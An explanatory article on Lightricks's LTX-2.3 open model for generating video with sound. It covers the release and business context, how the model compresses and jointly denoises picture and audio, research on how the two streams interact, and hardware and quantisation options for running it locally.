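# LTX-2.3: Lightricks's open model for video with sound, and the LTX Desktop app

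## What Lightricks released in March 2026

LTX-2.3 is an AI model that generates short video clips with matching sound. Lightricks, a software company in Jerusalem best known for the photo-editing app Facetune, released it on 5 March 2026, along with LTX Desktop, a free video editor built on the model. Anyone can download LTX-2.3 and run it on their own computer if its graphics card is powerful enough. LTX-2.5 succeeded it in August 2026, but LTX-2.3 is still available and in use.

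The documentation from LTX, the part of Lightricks that develops the model, lists text, images, video, audio and depth maps (images that encode how far each point is from the camera) as inputs. The model generates both picture and sound from text alone. It can also generate the motion that follows a still image, or the motion between a first and a last frame. A voice recording or a piece of music can set the timing of the picture. Lightricks also tags the model for text-to-audio and video-to-audio (generating a soundtrack for existing footage) on the *LTX-2.3* download page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

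Clips run to about 20 seconds. The headline specification on the LTX model page is 4K resolution at 50 frames per second, but users are unlikely to reach every limit at once, even on the company's own servers, which customers pay to use through an API (an interface that lets their programs send requests). The August entries of LTX's *API Changelog* (2026) list the longest recording that LTX-2.3 Pro accepts for audio-to-video as 20 seconds at 1080p and 10 seconds at 4K.

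In the launch post *LTX-2.3 and LTX Desktop*, Zeev Farbman, Lightricks's co-founder and chief executive, listed what the company released that day: the full model, a faster version, upscalers that enlarge its output, the code for training it further, and a beta of the editor. The release notes in LTX (2026) date the API version to 5 March and the open-source release to 26 March, but Farbman's post describes the files as already live on Hugging Face.

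### How such a model works

LTX-2.3 is a diffusion model. During training, the developers add random noise to real videos, and the network learns to predict how to remove it. To generate a clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of it with each pass through the network, called a denoising step, until a clip remains. The prompt guides every step.

Denoising raw pixels would take far too much computation, because twenty seconds of 1080p video at 25 frames per second contain about a billion pixels, each with three colour values. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), therefore compresses video into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and turns latents back into video at the end. Sound has its own VAE, and the model does all of its denoising on latents.

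The network that does the denoising is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots, so it is called a diffusion transformer, or DiT. It divides the latent into tokens, each representing a block of pixels over several frames or a slice of sound. When the network processes a token, it can use information from all the others, which is how a face can stay the same from the first second to the last and how lips can match speech. Longer and larger clips contain more tokens, and the amount of computation grows faster than the number of tokens. Lightricks told GamesBeat, for the article *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model*, that LTX-2, the direct predecessor of LTX-2.3, is not a language model. But both versions use one, Google's Gemma 3 12B, as the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that the video model can use.

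LTX-2.3 has about 22 billion parameters, up from 19 billion in LTX-2. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that a network learns in training. A model has "open weights" if its developer publishes them for download, whatever the licence allows. Lightricks usually calls its model "open source", which is a stronger claim than open weights.

The number of parameters also determines what hardware a user needs. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 22 billion parameters take up 44 GB, close to the 46.1 GB of the file Lightricks publishes. A graphics card works fast only on data in its own memory (VRAM), and the full file does not fit in the 32 GB on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-end consumer card. Lightricks also publishes quantised versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits but lose some quality.

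Distillation shortens generation time by training a second version of the model to reach in a few steps what the original reaches in many. The distilled LTX-2.3 needs 8 steps and works without guidance, a procedure in which the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, then pushes the result towards the prompt. Guidance adds computation to every step. The distilled model is much faster than the full one, but its file is exactly as large, so it is no easier to fit on a graphics card.

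A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small file of added weights that changes how a model behaves, for instance by giving its output a particular visual style.

With these terms the main files in the release make sense:

| File | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint ("dev") | 46.1 GB | The complete trainable model; many steps, with guidance |
| Distilled checkpoint | 46.1 GB | A result in 8 steps, without guidance |
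| Distilled LoRA | 7.61 GB | Gives the full checkpoint the distilled model's speed |
| Spatial upscaler, ×2 | 996 MB | Doubles the width and height of a latent |
| Spatial upscaler, ×1.5 | 1.09 GB | Enlarges a latent by half in each direction |
| Temporal upscaler, ×2 | 262 MB | Doubles the number of frames for smoother motion |

The upscalers make it possible to produce high-resolution video with less computation, by generating a low-resolution clip, enlarging its latent, and briefly denoising it again to fill in detail. Gemma is a separate download. About a month after the launch, Lightricks replaced the ×2 spatial upscaler to fix a problem with long videos. About a month after that, it added version 1.1 of the distilled checkpoint and its LoRA.

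### From LTX-Video to LTX-2.5

The line began with LTX-Video, which invideo's *LTX-2 and LTX-2.3* (2026) dates to 21 November 2024. Lightricks announced LTX-2, which generates sound along with the picture, on 23 October 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) judged Google's Veo 3.1 to be LTX-2's closest competitor, though Google does not let anyone download Veo. Lightricks published the LTX-2 weights on 6 January 2026. LTX-2.3 followed in March, with sharper detail, cleaner sound, fewer image-to-video clips that barely move, and native vertical video. LTX-2.5 came out on 11 August 2026.

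LTX-2.5 still has 22 billion parameters and generates picture and sound together. The most visible change is that a single generation can now contain several connected shots (a wide view, then a close-up) with the same characters, lighting and voices, whereas LTX-2.3 produces one continuous shot. According to Lightricks' model card (*LTX 2.5*), a new diffusion-based decoder gives sharper faces and more legible lettering, and a custom text encoder based on Gemma 4 loses fewer details of long prompts. The model can also predict how long a clip should last from the action in the prompt. LTX attributes part of the improvement to a larger, more heavily filtered training set and to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards better outputs. The company also released a raw pretrained checkpoint for developers who want to retrain the model for very different purposes, such as robotics.

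Little has changed so far for users of LTX-2.3 since it became the "previous generation". gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.3* (2026) described the change in September as a routine handover, with Lightricks still supporting the model and offering the weights. Anyone who has the files can keep using them whatever the company does next. In Lightricks's own tests, most LoRAs trained on LTX-2.3 ran unchanged on its successor, LTX-2.5, though a few did not. At launch, LTX-2.5 needed LTX-2.3's upscalers for multi-stage generation because Lightricks had not yet added new ones to the LTX-2.5 repository.

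API customers are in a weaker position, as the retirement of LTX-2 suggests. LTX announced that from 15 July 2026 it would answer requests for LTX-2 with LTX-2.3, at the old price, and that from 15 August such requests would fail. The August cutoff came a little over five months after LTX-2.3 became the default. The same interval after the launch of LTX-2.5 would end in January 2027, but this is only an extrapolation, and as of 2 December 2026 the changelog had no notice that LTX-2.3 would be removed. In late October, the company shut down the first version of its video-generation endpoints (the addresses programs send requests to), so customers who had built on them in March had to change their code to keep using any LTX model. LTX Desktop has since moved to LTX-2.5, according to LTX's *Official AI Information* (2026).

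### Why Lightricks gives the model away

Farbman and four others founded Lightricks in 2013. The company has raised $335 million from investors, and most of its income comes from Facetune. According to Calcalist's *Lightricks to split into two companies as it cuts another 75 jobs*, published in June 2026, the app brings in around $300 million a year, about $100 million of it net profit. By then, Lightricks had put about $150 million into its AI business.

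The company gives two kinds of reasons for publishing the weights. When it released LTX-2, Madalyn Johnson wrote in *LTX-2 Is Now Open Source* that creative AI should be open and collaborative, that researchers could build on the model, and that outside developers would make it more useful by adding tools and adapters. LTX also gives a commercial reason in the material it writes for AI assistants, where it calls free use "a deliberate adoption strategy" and describes the open model as the top of a sales funnel. Organisations with annual revenue under $10 million pay nothing, and larger ones need a paid licence.

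Farbman explained the pricing in Globes' *Lightricks spinoff uses video to train robots* (2026). An online video service might pay a percentage of the revenue it earns with the model, while an animation studio that runs the model on its own servers might pay according to how much it produces. Licensees usually supply their own computers, so LTX avoids the largest running cost of a hosted video service. The company sells licences to the model, so it also gains when outsiders improve the model for free. This commercial account explains the company's behaviour better than the idealistic one because it also explains the revenue threshold, but the two are compatible.

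The strategy depends on adoption, and the company's evidence for adoption is download counts. Lightricks told Reuters that users downloaded LTX-2 three million times in its first month on Hugging Face. In the March launch post, Farbman put the total at "nearly five million people". But Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, not people. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that the count includes requests that only ask for information about a file and fetch nothing, and its *Publisher Analytics* adds that the figures "are not deduplicated by user".

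Hugging Face's documented rule counts a download for every top-level weights file in repositories tagged "Diffusers", including LTX-2.3's. That repository had eight such files by late summer, so one person who fetched all of it would add eight downloads, and a rented server that fetches the model again for each job adds more every time. In July 2026, Lightricks's *LTX-2.3* collection on Hugging Face listed 2.17 million downloads for the main repository and 790,000 for one of the quantised versions, apparently for the preceding 30 days. These figures indicate heavy use but not the number of users, which is almost certainly below five million.

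### Layoffs and the planned split

When Lightricks released LTX-2.3, it had already decided to separate its consumer apps from its LTX business, according to an internal memo that Echo Wang reported on for Reuters on 23 February 2026. Investors were part of the reason for the split. Shlomo Dovrat, a venture capitalist on the Lightricks board, told Reuters that even a software business growing at 25% would not get the valuation of a pure AI company. A separate LTX could also raise its own money.

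In June the company laid off 75 people, 17% of its staff, most of them in software and product development in Israel. It was also hiring. Farbman told Calcalist that building AI models "requires a different kind of talent", meaning people who had built such models before. The plan assigned about 250 employees to LTX, led by Farbman, and about 100 to the Facetune company, led by Asaf Porat, a former deputy chief executive of the advertising company Outbrain.

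LTX is expensive to run. Farbman told Globes in August that the company spends about $50 million a year on training with huge amounts of internet video. (A subheading in the article gives the figure as "$50 million per model", but Farbman's quoted words refer to a year.) Lightricks told Calcalist that licences were bringing in revenue at a rate of tens of millions of dollars a year, mainly from large technology companies and other big corporations. That may or may not cover the training, and there are also 250 salaries to pay. Facetune's profits have covered the shortfall until now, but a full separation would presumably end that.

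This may be why Farbman now presents LTX as more than a maker of video tools. A model that can predict the next frames of a video can also help a robot predict the results of its movements. LTX wants to sell robotics start-ups the foundation model they cannot afford to train.

LTX has described itself since June 2026 as a separate business unit, which is not yet an independent company. In August, Globes reported that Lightricks expected to complete the legal separation by the end of the year if the Israel Tax Authority approved it. Each company would then have its own board and management and raise its own funds. By early December, there appeared to be no public report that the authority had approved the separation or that Lightricks had completed it.

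## How the model makes picture and sound together

Suppose a user types this prompt: "A woman plays the violin under a railway bridge, lowers her bow and says, 'That was the last one.'" The user asks for 121 frames at 24 frames per second, about five seconds, at 1280 by 704 pixels. LTX-2.3 turns the prompt into numbers, fills two latents with random noise, one for the picture and one for the sound, denoises them together and then decodes each. The size of the latents determines how much computation the rest of the system must do.

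Lightricks has published the design, though mostly for earlier versions. *LTX-Video* (HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues, 2025) describes the first model, which was silent, and *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that added sound. Information on LTX-2.3 itself comes from the five improvements Farbman listed at launch and from the settings of the released networks, which are more specific.

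### Compressing the picture

The video VAE cuts each frame into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and handles eight consecutive frames at a time. Each of the resulting blocks becomes 128 numbers, and those 128 numbers are one token. A block contains 8,192 pixels with three colour values each:

```
32 × 32 × 8 × 3 = 24,576 numbers in
24,576 ÷ 128    = 192 numbers in for each number out
```

HaCohen and colleagues give this ratio of 1:192 for LTX-Video, and LTX-2.3 keeps the same blocks and 128 numbers. The VAE encodes the first frame of a clip on its own, so Lightricks' *LTX-Core*, the documentation of the model's code library, requires a frame count that is one more than a multiple of eight, such as 121. The first frame is also compressed less, to 128 numbers for every 1,024 pixels (a ratio of 1:24).

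The example clip is 40 blocks wide (1280 ÷ 32) and 22 blocks high (704 ÷ 32). The more familiar height of 720 is not divisible by 32. Along the time axis, the clip has one block for the first frame and 15 for the other 120 frames. That makes 40 × 22 × 16 = 14,080 tokens.

Other video models of the time compressed less. HunyuanVideo, for instance, reduced each block of 8 by 8 pixels over 4 frames to 16 numbers, then combined each 2 by 2 group of results into a token. The table shows each compression scheme from HaCohen and colleagues' comparison applied to the example clip.

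| Models | Block (pixels × pixels × frames) | Numbers per block | Compression | Pixels per token | Tokens for the example clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX | 8 × 8 × 4, then 2 × 2 grouping | 16 | 1:48 | 1,024 | 109,120 |
| MovieGen, PyramidFlow | 8 × 8 × 8, then 2 × 2 grouping | 16 | 1:96 | 2,048 | 56,320 |
| LTX-Video | 32 × 32 × 8 | 128 | 1:192 | 8,192 | 14,080 |

Self-attention lets every token draw on every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. A sequence of 14,080 tokens forms about 198 million pairs, while one of 109,120 tokens forms 11.9 billion, 60 times as many. Not all of a transformer's computation grows this fast, but the compression is the main reason LTX models are quick for their size.

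Compression loses fine detail. In a frame 1280 pixels wide, a face 128 pixels across covers about 16 tokens. At half that resolution it covers four, which have to encode the eyes, mouth, hair and their movement over a third of a second. Some of the original texture does not fit into those 512 numbers, so the decoder has to fill in something plausible.

The transformer removes noise in a limited number of steps, which always leaves a small error. Decoders normally train on clean latents, so this error can show up as visible artefacts. HaCohen and colleagues found that the effect is worse at high compression, especially in areas of fine texture.

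To solve this problem in LTX-Video, Lightricks had the decoder do the last denoising step. They trained it to turn latents with a little noise mixed in (between 0 and 0.2, on a scale where 1 is pure noise) directly into clean pixels. The transformer can only produce latents, but this decoder could add texture that the latents have no room to store. In an internal study, viewers strongly preferred clips made this way to clips from a decoder that did no denoising, especially when there was a lot of motion. The paper gives no percentages for that study.

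Lightricks also changed how it trained LTX-Video's VAE. A second network received the original and reconstructed pictures side by side and had to pick out the original, which reduced the artefacts. In a common method, the second network classifies a single picture as real or reconstructed, but one picture alone does not show whether a blurred patch is a fault or a background that was out of focus in the original.

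An outside test of this first VAE was fairly favourable. *TURBOVSR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares it with an image VAE that does not compress time, using each to compress and restore several 1080p clips. Differences, for example in the texture of clothing, were visible only on close inspection. LTX's VAE did better on portraits and animals and worse on rapid motion and repetitive patterns. This was a pilot on a few typical scenes, judged by eye, and the researchers needed the VAE only for enlarging videos, where a low-resolution video already supplies most of the picture.

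The rebuilt VAE in LTX-2.3 keeps only part of this design. The compression is the same, and the encoder still works forwards in time, so that the first frame can stand alone. The decoder no longer denoises; it takes no noise level as an input and only converts latents to pixels. LTX-Video also injected random noise inside the decoder to vary the fine texture, but LTX-2 had already dropped this step.

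Lightricks replaced them with a decoder that has four enlarging stages (LTX-2 had three) and was trained on better data with what Farbman calls "an improved recipe". According to the post, hair and edges were too soft in earlier versions, particularly at low resolutions, and the new version gives sharper detail at every size. The post includes no measurements. The new VAE also has a new latent space, in which the same 128 positions encode the picture differently, so LTX-2.3's decoder can't use a latent from LTX-2.

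LTX-2.5 brought back the older idea in another form, with a diffusion-based decoder. Lightricks' *LTX 2.5 Diffusers* lists this decoder alongside an ordinary convolutional VAE. Apparently a plain decoder could still be improved on at this level of compression.

### Compressing the sound

Sound goes through a similar process with one extra stage. The software first converts the recording to stereo at 16,000 samples per second. For each channel, it then computes a mel spectrogram, which charts the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. LTX-2 uses 64 bands and measures them 100 times per second.

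The audio VAE combines four moments at a time into one token, which gives 25 tokens per second. Each token again consists of 128 numbers, which represent 512 values in the two spectrograms (4 moments × 64 bands × 2 channels). Sound is compressed much less than the picture, but the five seconds under the railway bridge still take only about 126 sound tokens, compared with 14,080 for the picture.

HaCohen and colleagues give several reasons for using two VAEs instead of one shared latent. Lightricks can choose the compression for each kind of signal independently. Video tokens need positions in space and time, while sound tokens need only a position in time. Separate latents also make it easy to hold one fixed and generate the other, such as when a user has a finished recording and wants video to match it.

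A spectrogram records how strong each frequency is but leaves out the exact alignment of the waves, so it can't be played directly. A vocoder, another neural network, generates a waveform that fits the spectrogram. LTX-2's vocoder is an enlarged stereo version of HiFi-GAN, a network that other researchers designed for speech. It outputs 24,000 samples per second.

LTX-2.3 has a new vocoder that works in two stages. The first rebuilds a waveform at 16,000 samples per second, and the second extends it to 48,000, a standard rate for video production. A digital recording can only contain frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the spectrogram covers nothing above 8,000 hertz. The second stage estimates everything higher, such as the shimmer of a cymbal or part of the hiss in an "s". The sound should therefore be brighter than LTX-2's, but a 48,000-sample-per-second file from LTX-2.3 holds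 less real information than a recording made at that rate can.

Lightricks also removed training clips with silence, noise or audio artefacts. Farbman says the two changes together reduced random sounds and dropouts and aligned the sound more closely with the picture. The filtering probably did more to reduce the random sounds and dropouts, since a vocoder mostly turns what is already in the spectrogram into sound.

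### Reading the prompt

LTX-Video used T5-XXL, an older text encoder from Google. With LTX-2, Lightricks switched to Gemma 3 12B, largely to improve speech. To make the violinist say "That was the last one" with the right lip movements, the model needs information about how the words sound as well as what they mean.

Language models such as Gemma have two drawbacks for this purpose. They are built to predict the next word, so the numbers in their last layer are specialised for that. They also process each word using only the words before it. In the example, Gemma's representation of "woman" cannot reflect the later words that say she speaks.

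HaCohen and colleagues address the first drawback by taking features from every layer of Gemma because, they say, early layers hold more about how words sound and later layers more about what they mean. In LTX-2, this gives 49 sets of 3,840 numbers for each token of text. The software rescales each set, joins them into one list of 188,160 numbers, and reduces the list to 3,840 numbers by multiplying it by a learned matrix with over 700 million parameters. Lightricks trained the matrix briefly together with the video model, then froze it, and never changed Gemma.

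The text connector deals with the second drawback. It is a small transformer in which every position can draw on every other, so "woman" can now take in information from the end of the sentence. The picture and the sound have separate connectors, so the two streams receive different versions of the same prompt.

The connector also adds what the paper calls "thinking tokens" and Lightricks' code calls registers. Prompts vary in length, and software usually fills the unused positions with meaningless padding. LTX-2 instead fills them with learned vectors, which start out the same for every prompt, and the connector then adds information about the prompt as a whole. They may also hold details that the prompt implies without stating. Despite their name, the tokens don't produce a chain of reasoning, and the paper says the model has no explicit reasoning abilities. The paper credits them with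 more accurate pronunciation and better handling of complex prompts, but it reports no test comparing results with and without them.

The connectors in LTX-2.3 are much larger. Each has eight layers, up from two, and is now as wide as the stream it serves. Farbman says this makes the model follow complex prompts more accurately, especially those with several subjects, spatial relationships or a specific style. Farbman also advises users who had been simplifying their prompts to be more specific again.

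To caption the training clips for LTX-2, Lightricks built a system that describes everything visible and audible, including camera movement, lighting, music, background noise, and a transcript of any dialogue that identifies the speaker, language and accent. The captions leave out emotional interpretation, so a prompt that describes specific sights and sounds resembles them more closely than one such as "a moving farewell".

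### From noise to a clip

The model now has its text input and two latents full of random noise. LTX models use a form of diffusion called flow matching, also known as rectified flow. During training, the software takes the latent of a real clip, z₀, and some random noise, ε, and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

```
noisy latent:  zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε
velocity:      v  = ε − z₀
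```

The network receives the noisy latent, the value of t and the text, and has to predict the velocity, which is the direction from the clean latent to the noise. To generate a clip, the software starts at t = 1 with pure noise and repeatedly moves a small distance the opposite way:

```
one step:  new z = z − Δt · v
```

For example, if one number in a latent has a clean value of 2 and the noise is −1, the halfway mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. A step of Δt = 0.5 then gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, the clean value.

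The model would need only one step if its predictions were perfect, but when the latent is nearly all noise, many different clips could have produced it. Lightricks trains the network to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is the average of those clips, and the average of a violinist facing left and one facing right is a blur. A short step toward that average settles some of the layout, which leaves fewer possibilities for the next prediction to average over, and so on. Hugging Face's software uses 30 steps by default for the full checkpoint.

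Neighbouring tokens in a large clip have a lot in common, so a given amount of noise hides less of the content. HaCohen and colleagues therefore trained LTX-Video at higher noise levels when a clip had more tokens. LTX-2's schedule for generating clips also adapts to the number of tokens.

Flow matching also gives the model a simple way to start from a photograph. LTX-Video can give each token its own value of t, while most diffusion models use one value for the entire latent. The software encodes the photograph as the first frame and marks its tokens as clean or nearly clean, while all others start as noise. During training, Lightricks occasionally left the first frame almost free of noise, and the network learned to use that frame without additional parameters.

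Users of LTX-2 complained that many image-to-video clips froze or turned into a slow pan across a still picture (the "Ken Burns" effect). Farbman says that Lightricks reworked the training of LTX-2.3 to reduce this, along with unexpected cuts and drift from the original image, but does not say how. The model's design still causes some stillness when a user places an image in the middle or at the end of a clip. The image then occupies a block of eight frames, which tend to be static, according to Hugging Face's *LTX-2* documentation. The first frame does not have this problem because it has a block to itself.

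The fifth change is portrait video, up to 1080 by 1920 pixels. LTX-Video had trained on many combinations of width, height and length at once, and HaCohen and colleagues reported that it generalised well to combinations it had not seen. Lightricks still added vertical clips to the training data for LTX-2.3, apparently because this generalisation was not enough for phone videos. A tall frame has positions lower than any in a landscape frame of the same size, and people compose vertical shots differently, with a single person filling the height of the picture.

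### Two streams, joined in time

Before LTX-2, the usual way to make video with sound was to generate either the picture or the sound first and then add the other. HaCohen and colleagues argue that neither order works well because picture and sound depend on each other. When the violinist speaks under the bridge, the shape of her lips depends on her words, and the echo of her voice depends on the bridge. A model that generates the picture first has to move her lips before it has the words, while one that generates the sound first has to produce the echo before it has the bridge.

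LTX-2 therefore denoises both at once, in a transformer with two parallel streams. Each has 48 blocks, and every block carries out four operations in order:

1. Self-attention, in which picture tokens exchange information with picture tokens and sound tokens with sound tokens.
2. Attention to the text, with each stream using its own version of the prompt.
3. Cross-attention between the streams, in both directions.
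4. A feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

The video stream is twice as wide as the audio stream, with 4,096 numbers per token against 2,048. The paper's abstract gives their sizes as 14 billion and 5 billion parameters, which add up to the 19 billion that Lightricks states for LTX-2, but its conclusion gives 13 billion and 3 billion. The paper does not explain the difference, but probably only the higher figures include the cross-attention between the streams. Without it, 48 blocks of self-attention, text attention and feed-forward layers come to 12.9 billion parameters at the larger width and 3.2 billion at the smaller, if the feed-forward layers have the same proportions as in LTX-Video.

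LTX-2.3 has 22 billion parameters, but both streams still have 48 blocks and the same widths. Part of the growth comes from the larger text connectors, which by the same kind of count have about 2 billion parameters, up from 0.7 billion.

The audio stream adds more to memory use than to running time. Based on the 5 billion figure, its weights take up 10 GB at 16 bits per parameter. But it processes only 126 tokens in the example, so its own layers do well under one per cent as much arithmetic as the video stream's layers.

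Cross-attention keeps the bow and the note in sync. To let attention account for position, the software rotates each token's numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position, a method called rotary position embedding. Within the video stream, position has horizontal, vertical and time coordinates, while within the audio stream it is time alone. When the streams exchange information, the software uses only the time. Attention can easily match a sound token at 2.0 seconds with the picture tokens around 2.0 seconds, but it has to rely on the tokens' content to find the right part of the frame.

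It seems to work, at least in the examples HaCohen and colleagues chose to show. In their attention maps, the model's attention follows a car across the frame, moves from one speaker to the other, and settles on the lips in a close-up. They acknowledge that in scenes with several speakers the model sometimes gives a line to the wrong character. Timing alone cannot prevent this, because all the characters are on screen at the same time.

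The paper also claims that the streams align to within less than a frame, though it reports no measurement of the offset. Each picture token covers eight frames, or a third of a second at 24 frames per second, and about eight sound tokens fit in the same interval. The 128 numbers in a picture token therefore have to encode the exact moment when the bow leaves the string.

Both streams place their tokens on a time axis scaled to 20 seconds. According to the paper, clips begin to drift, lose synchronisation or become repetitive after about 20 seconds.

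To regulate how much passes between the streams, the software also scales the result of the cross-attention by a factor that depends on how noisy the other stream is at that point. If a user supplies a finished recording, the sound is clean from the first step while the picture is still pure noise, so the network can use a different factor for each stream.

### Guidance with separate weights

At each step the full checkpoint also applies guidance. Besides the usual comparison between predictions with and without the text, LTX-2 makes a second one, between predictions with and without the other stream. HaCohen and colleagues give a formula that, in words, reads:

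```
guided = full + s_text  × (full − without text)
              + s_cross × (full − without the other stream)
```

Here "full" is the prediction with both the text and the other stream, and s_text and s_cross are the two weights. Suppose that, for a single number in the picture latent, the full prediction is 1.0, the prediction without text is 0.8, and the prediction without sound is 0.9. The paper uses a weight of 3 for both terms in the video stream, so the result is 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.9. For the audio stream it uses 7 for the text and 3 for the picture, so the same three values would give 1.0 + 7 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.7. The paper reports that raising the cross-modal weight improves synchronisation and makes picture and sound fit each other better, but it presents this as an impression and gives no figures.

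Guidance weights can follow either of two conventions, as Hugging Face explains in its documentation. In the paper's formula, a weight of 0 turns a term off. In Hugging Face's software for LTX, a scale of 1 does, so a scale of 3 there equals a weight of 2 in the formula. If the weights in the example are read as software scales, the result is 1.0 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.6 for the picture and 2.4 for the sound. The recommended scales for LTX-2.3 are 3, 3, 7 and 3, the same numbers as in the paper. The paper therefore probably quotes software settings next to a formula written in the other convention, and these numbers can be used in the software unchanged.

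The software has a third term as well, called spatio-temporal guidance. It makes a deliberately poor prediction by skipping the self-attention in one block (number 28 in LTX-2.3, counting from zero) and pushes the result away from it, which should give sharper and steadier video. A final correction, rescaling, counteracts the overexposed look that strong guidance can cause. Hugging Face lists these settings for LTX-2.3:

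| Setting | Picture | Sound | Off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text guidance | 3.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Cross-modal guidance | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Spatio-temporal guidance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Rescaling | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The prediction "without text" usually uses a negative prompt rather than no text. This prompt lists things the user does not want, such as "blurry" or "distorted".

Picture and sound have separate guidance settings because a single setting would force a compromise. According to LTX, raising the guidance to improve the picture also affects synchronisation, and correcting the synchronisation can spoil the visual style. With every guidance term active, each step needs four predictions: one with the prompt, one with the negative prompt, one with the skipped self-attention and one with the streams cut off from each other. Thirty steps therefore take 120 passes through the network,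 compared with 8 for the distilled checkpoint.

### How much picture and sound influence each other

In 2026, two research groups tested whether the video and audio streams work together as closely as designed. This is hard to judge from ordinary clips because, if the prompt mentions a violin, the video stream can generate the image of one and the audio stream its sound without exchanging any information.

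Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Co-Generation*, avoided this problem by leaving details out of the prompt. They gave LTX-2.3, LTX-2 and two other open models prompts at three levels of detail, from "a musical instrument" through "a string instrument" to "a guitar", with similar series for animals and human voices. For each prompt they generated 100 clips from different random noise. Separate classifiers identified the instrument in the picture and in the sound, and the researchers counted how often the two agreed.

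Picture and sound can agree by chance. If each stream independently produced a guitar 90% of the time and a violin otherwise, the two would still agree in 82% of clips (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). To measure this chance agreement, the researchers also paired the picture of one clip with the sound of another made from the same prompt. Agreement fell in all four models as the prompts became vaguer. At the vaguest level, where the prompt didn't specify an instrument, most of the models did little better than the shuffled pairs, which means that the instrument shown and the instrument heard were almost independent.

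The cross-attention in the LTX models carries some of this information. When the researchers switched it off, the match between picture and sound dropped substantially in both LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 but barely changed in the other two models. In another test, they gave one stream a specific prompt and the other a vague one. In the LTX models, the stream with the vague prompt followed the specific prompt more often than chance, but much less often than when it received that prompt itself, so text is still the more reliable way to guide both streams.

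The separate text connectors may contribute to the problem, since each could fill in an unstated detail differently, but this is only a guess from the design. The test is also limited because its prompts were single short sentences, much barer than the captions Lightricks trained on, and because classifiers make mistakes. Still, it concerns LTX-2.3 directly, and it suggests that users who care which instrument plays, which animal calls or what kind of voice speaks should say so in the prompt.

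In *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal*, Rahamim, Samuel and colleagues (2026) used LTX-2 to study which stream has more influence. They converted the attention scores in each direction to show which parts of the picture belong to a given moment of sound. The scores that the audio stream uses to draw on the picture showed this clearly. The scores in the opposite direction, through which sound shapes the picture, showed it much less clearly. The cross-attention runs both ways, but in practice the sound adapts to the picture more than the reverse.

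To correct this, they trained a LoRA that pulls the weaker set of scores towards the stronger. On 500 test prompts, the average synchronisation error fell from 0.804 to 0.752, about 6%, with no loss of picture or sound quality. The gain is modest, and their reported margins of error overlap slightly. Either the LoRA closed only part of the gap or most of the timing errors have some other cause.

Jung and colleagues also tried a remedy, this time on LTX-2.3. They trained the model further to tie each stream's internal features to those that existing recognition networks compute from both the picture and the sound. This improved the match in meaning on all three benchmarks they used. Neither group had to rebuild the two-stream transformer, so at least some of the weak coordination seems to come from Lightricks's training rather than the architecture.

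## Running the model on your own machine

What a home user can do with LTX-2.3 depends mostly on the graphics card's memory, so it makes sense to check how much the card has before choosing a checkpoint or a program. Lightricks writes its code for Nvidia cards, and the figures here are for those cards.

### Fitting the model on a graphics card

The full and distilled checkpoints each take up 46.1 GB in bf16, a format that uses 16 bits per parameter. Gemma, the text encoder, has 12 billion parameters and takes up another 24 GB. Loading one checkpoint with Gemma therefore takes about 70 GB of the card's memory, before any of the clip is stored. An 80 GB data-centre card such as Nvidia's A100 or H100 can hold all of this, and LTX's *System Requirements* recommends one. The stated minimum is 32 GB of VRAM, 32 GB of system memory and 100 GB of disk space.

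The simplest way to save VRAM is to load the parts one at a time. Gemma is needed only to encode the prompt, so a program can clear it from the card before loading the video model. Peak VRAM use is then the size of the largest part, 46 GB, instead of the sum of all the parts. *LTX-2 Pipelines*, Lightricks' manual for its generation scripts, lists clearing the card between stages as the default. The only drawback is extra loading time, and users with enough VRAM can turn it off.

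Quantisation saves more. The table shows what the arithmetic gives at each precision:

| Bits per weight | Checkpoint | Gemma | Both loaded at once | Loaded in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (bf16) | 46 GB | 24 GB | 70 GB | 46 GB |
| 8 (fp8) | 23 GB | 12 GB | 35 GB | 23 GB |
| 4 (such as Nvidia's NVFP4) | 12 GB | 6 GB | 18 GB | 12 GB |

Real files are usually larger because their makers keep sensitive weights at higher precision. AlphaNeural's *Compress LTX-2.3 from 46GB → 13GB while maintaining most of the quality* offers two 4-bit versions, of about 21 GB and 13 GB. The smaller one keeps the first and last of the model's 48 blocks at 16 bits and the blocks next to them at 8 bits.

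In *LTX 2.3 quants*, Hippotes timed several formats of the distilled checkpoint on a 32 GB RTX 5090, generating the same five-second clip with each. The 16-bit version took 87 seconds, an 8-bit version 61 and a 4-bit version 54. The 16-bit file doesn't fit on that card, so part of it must have stayed in system memory, which probably explains much of the extra time. Going from 8 bits to 4 saved only 7 seconds, so the main benefit is lower memory use. Hippotes found the smaller formats a bit "fuzzy" around the edges, but thought motion, sound and lighting held up. This is one user's impression, without scores or a blind comparison.

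Very low precision also causes problems with LoRAs. AlphaNeural warns that the 13 GB version has known compatibility problems with them and supplies special loading tools. The problems probably occur because a LoRA makes small changes to the weights, and 4 bits can represent only 16 values at a given scale, so rounding can erase those changes.

The best format also depends on the age of the card. Nvidia's RTX 40 series and later can calculate directly in fp8, and the RTX 50 series can also use 4-bit formats. The RTX 30 series can do neither efficiently, so Winnougan converted the model to 8-bit integers for those cards in *LTX-2.3 INT8 Quantized Models*. In Lightricks's scripts, the `fp8-cast` option converts the ordinary 16-bit checkpoint to fp8 as it loads. This saves memory on the card, but the user still has to download all 46.1 GB.

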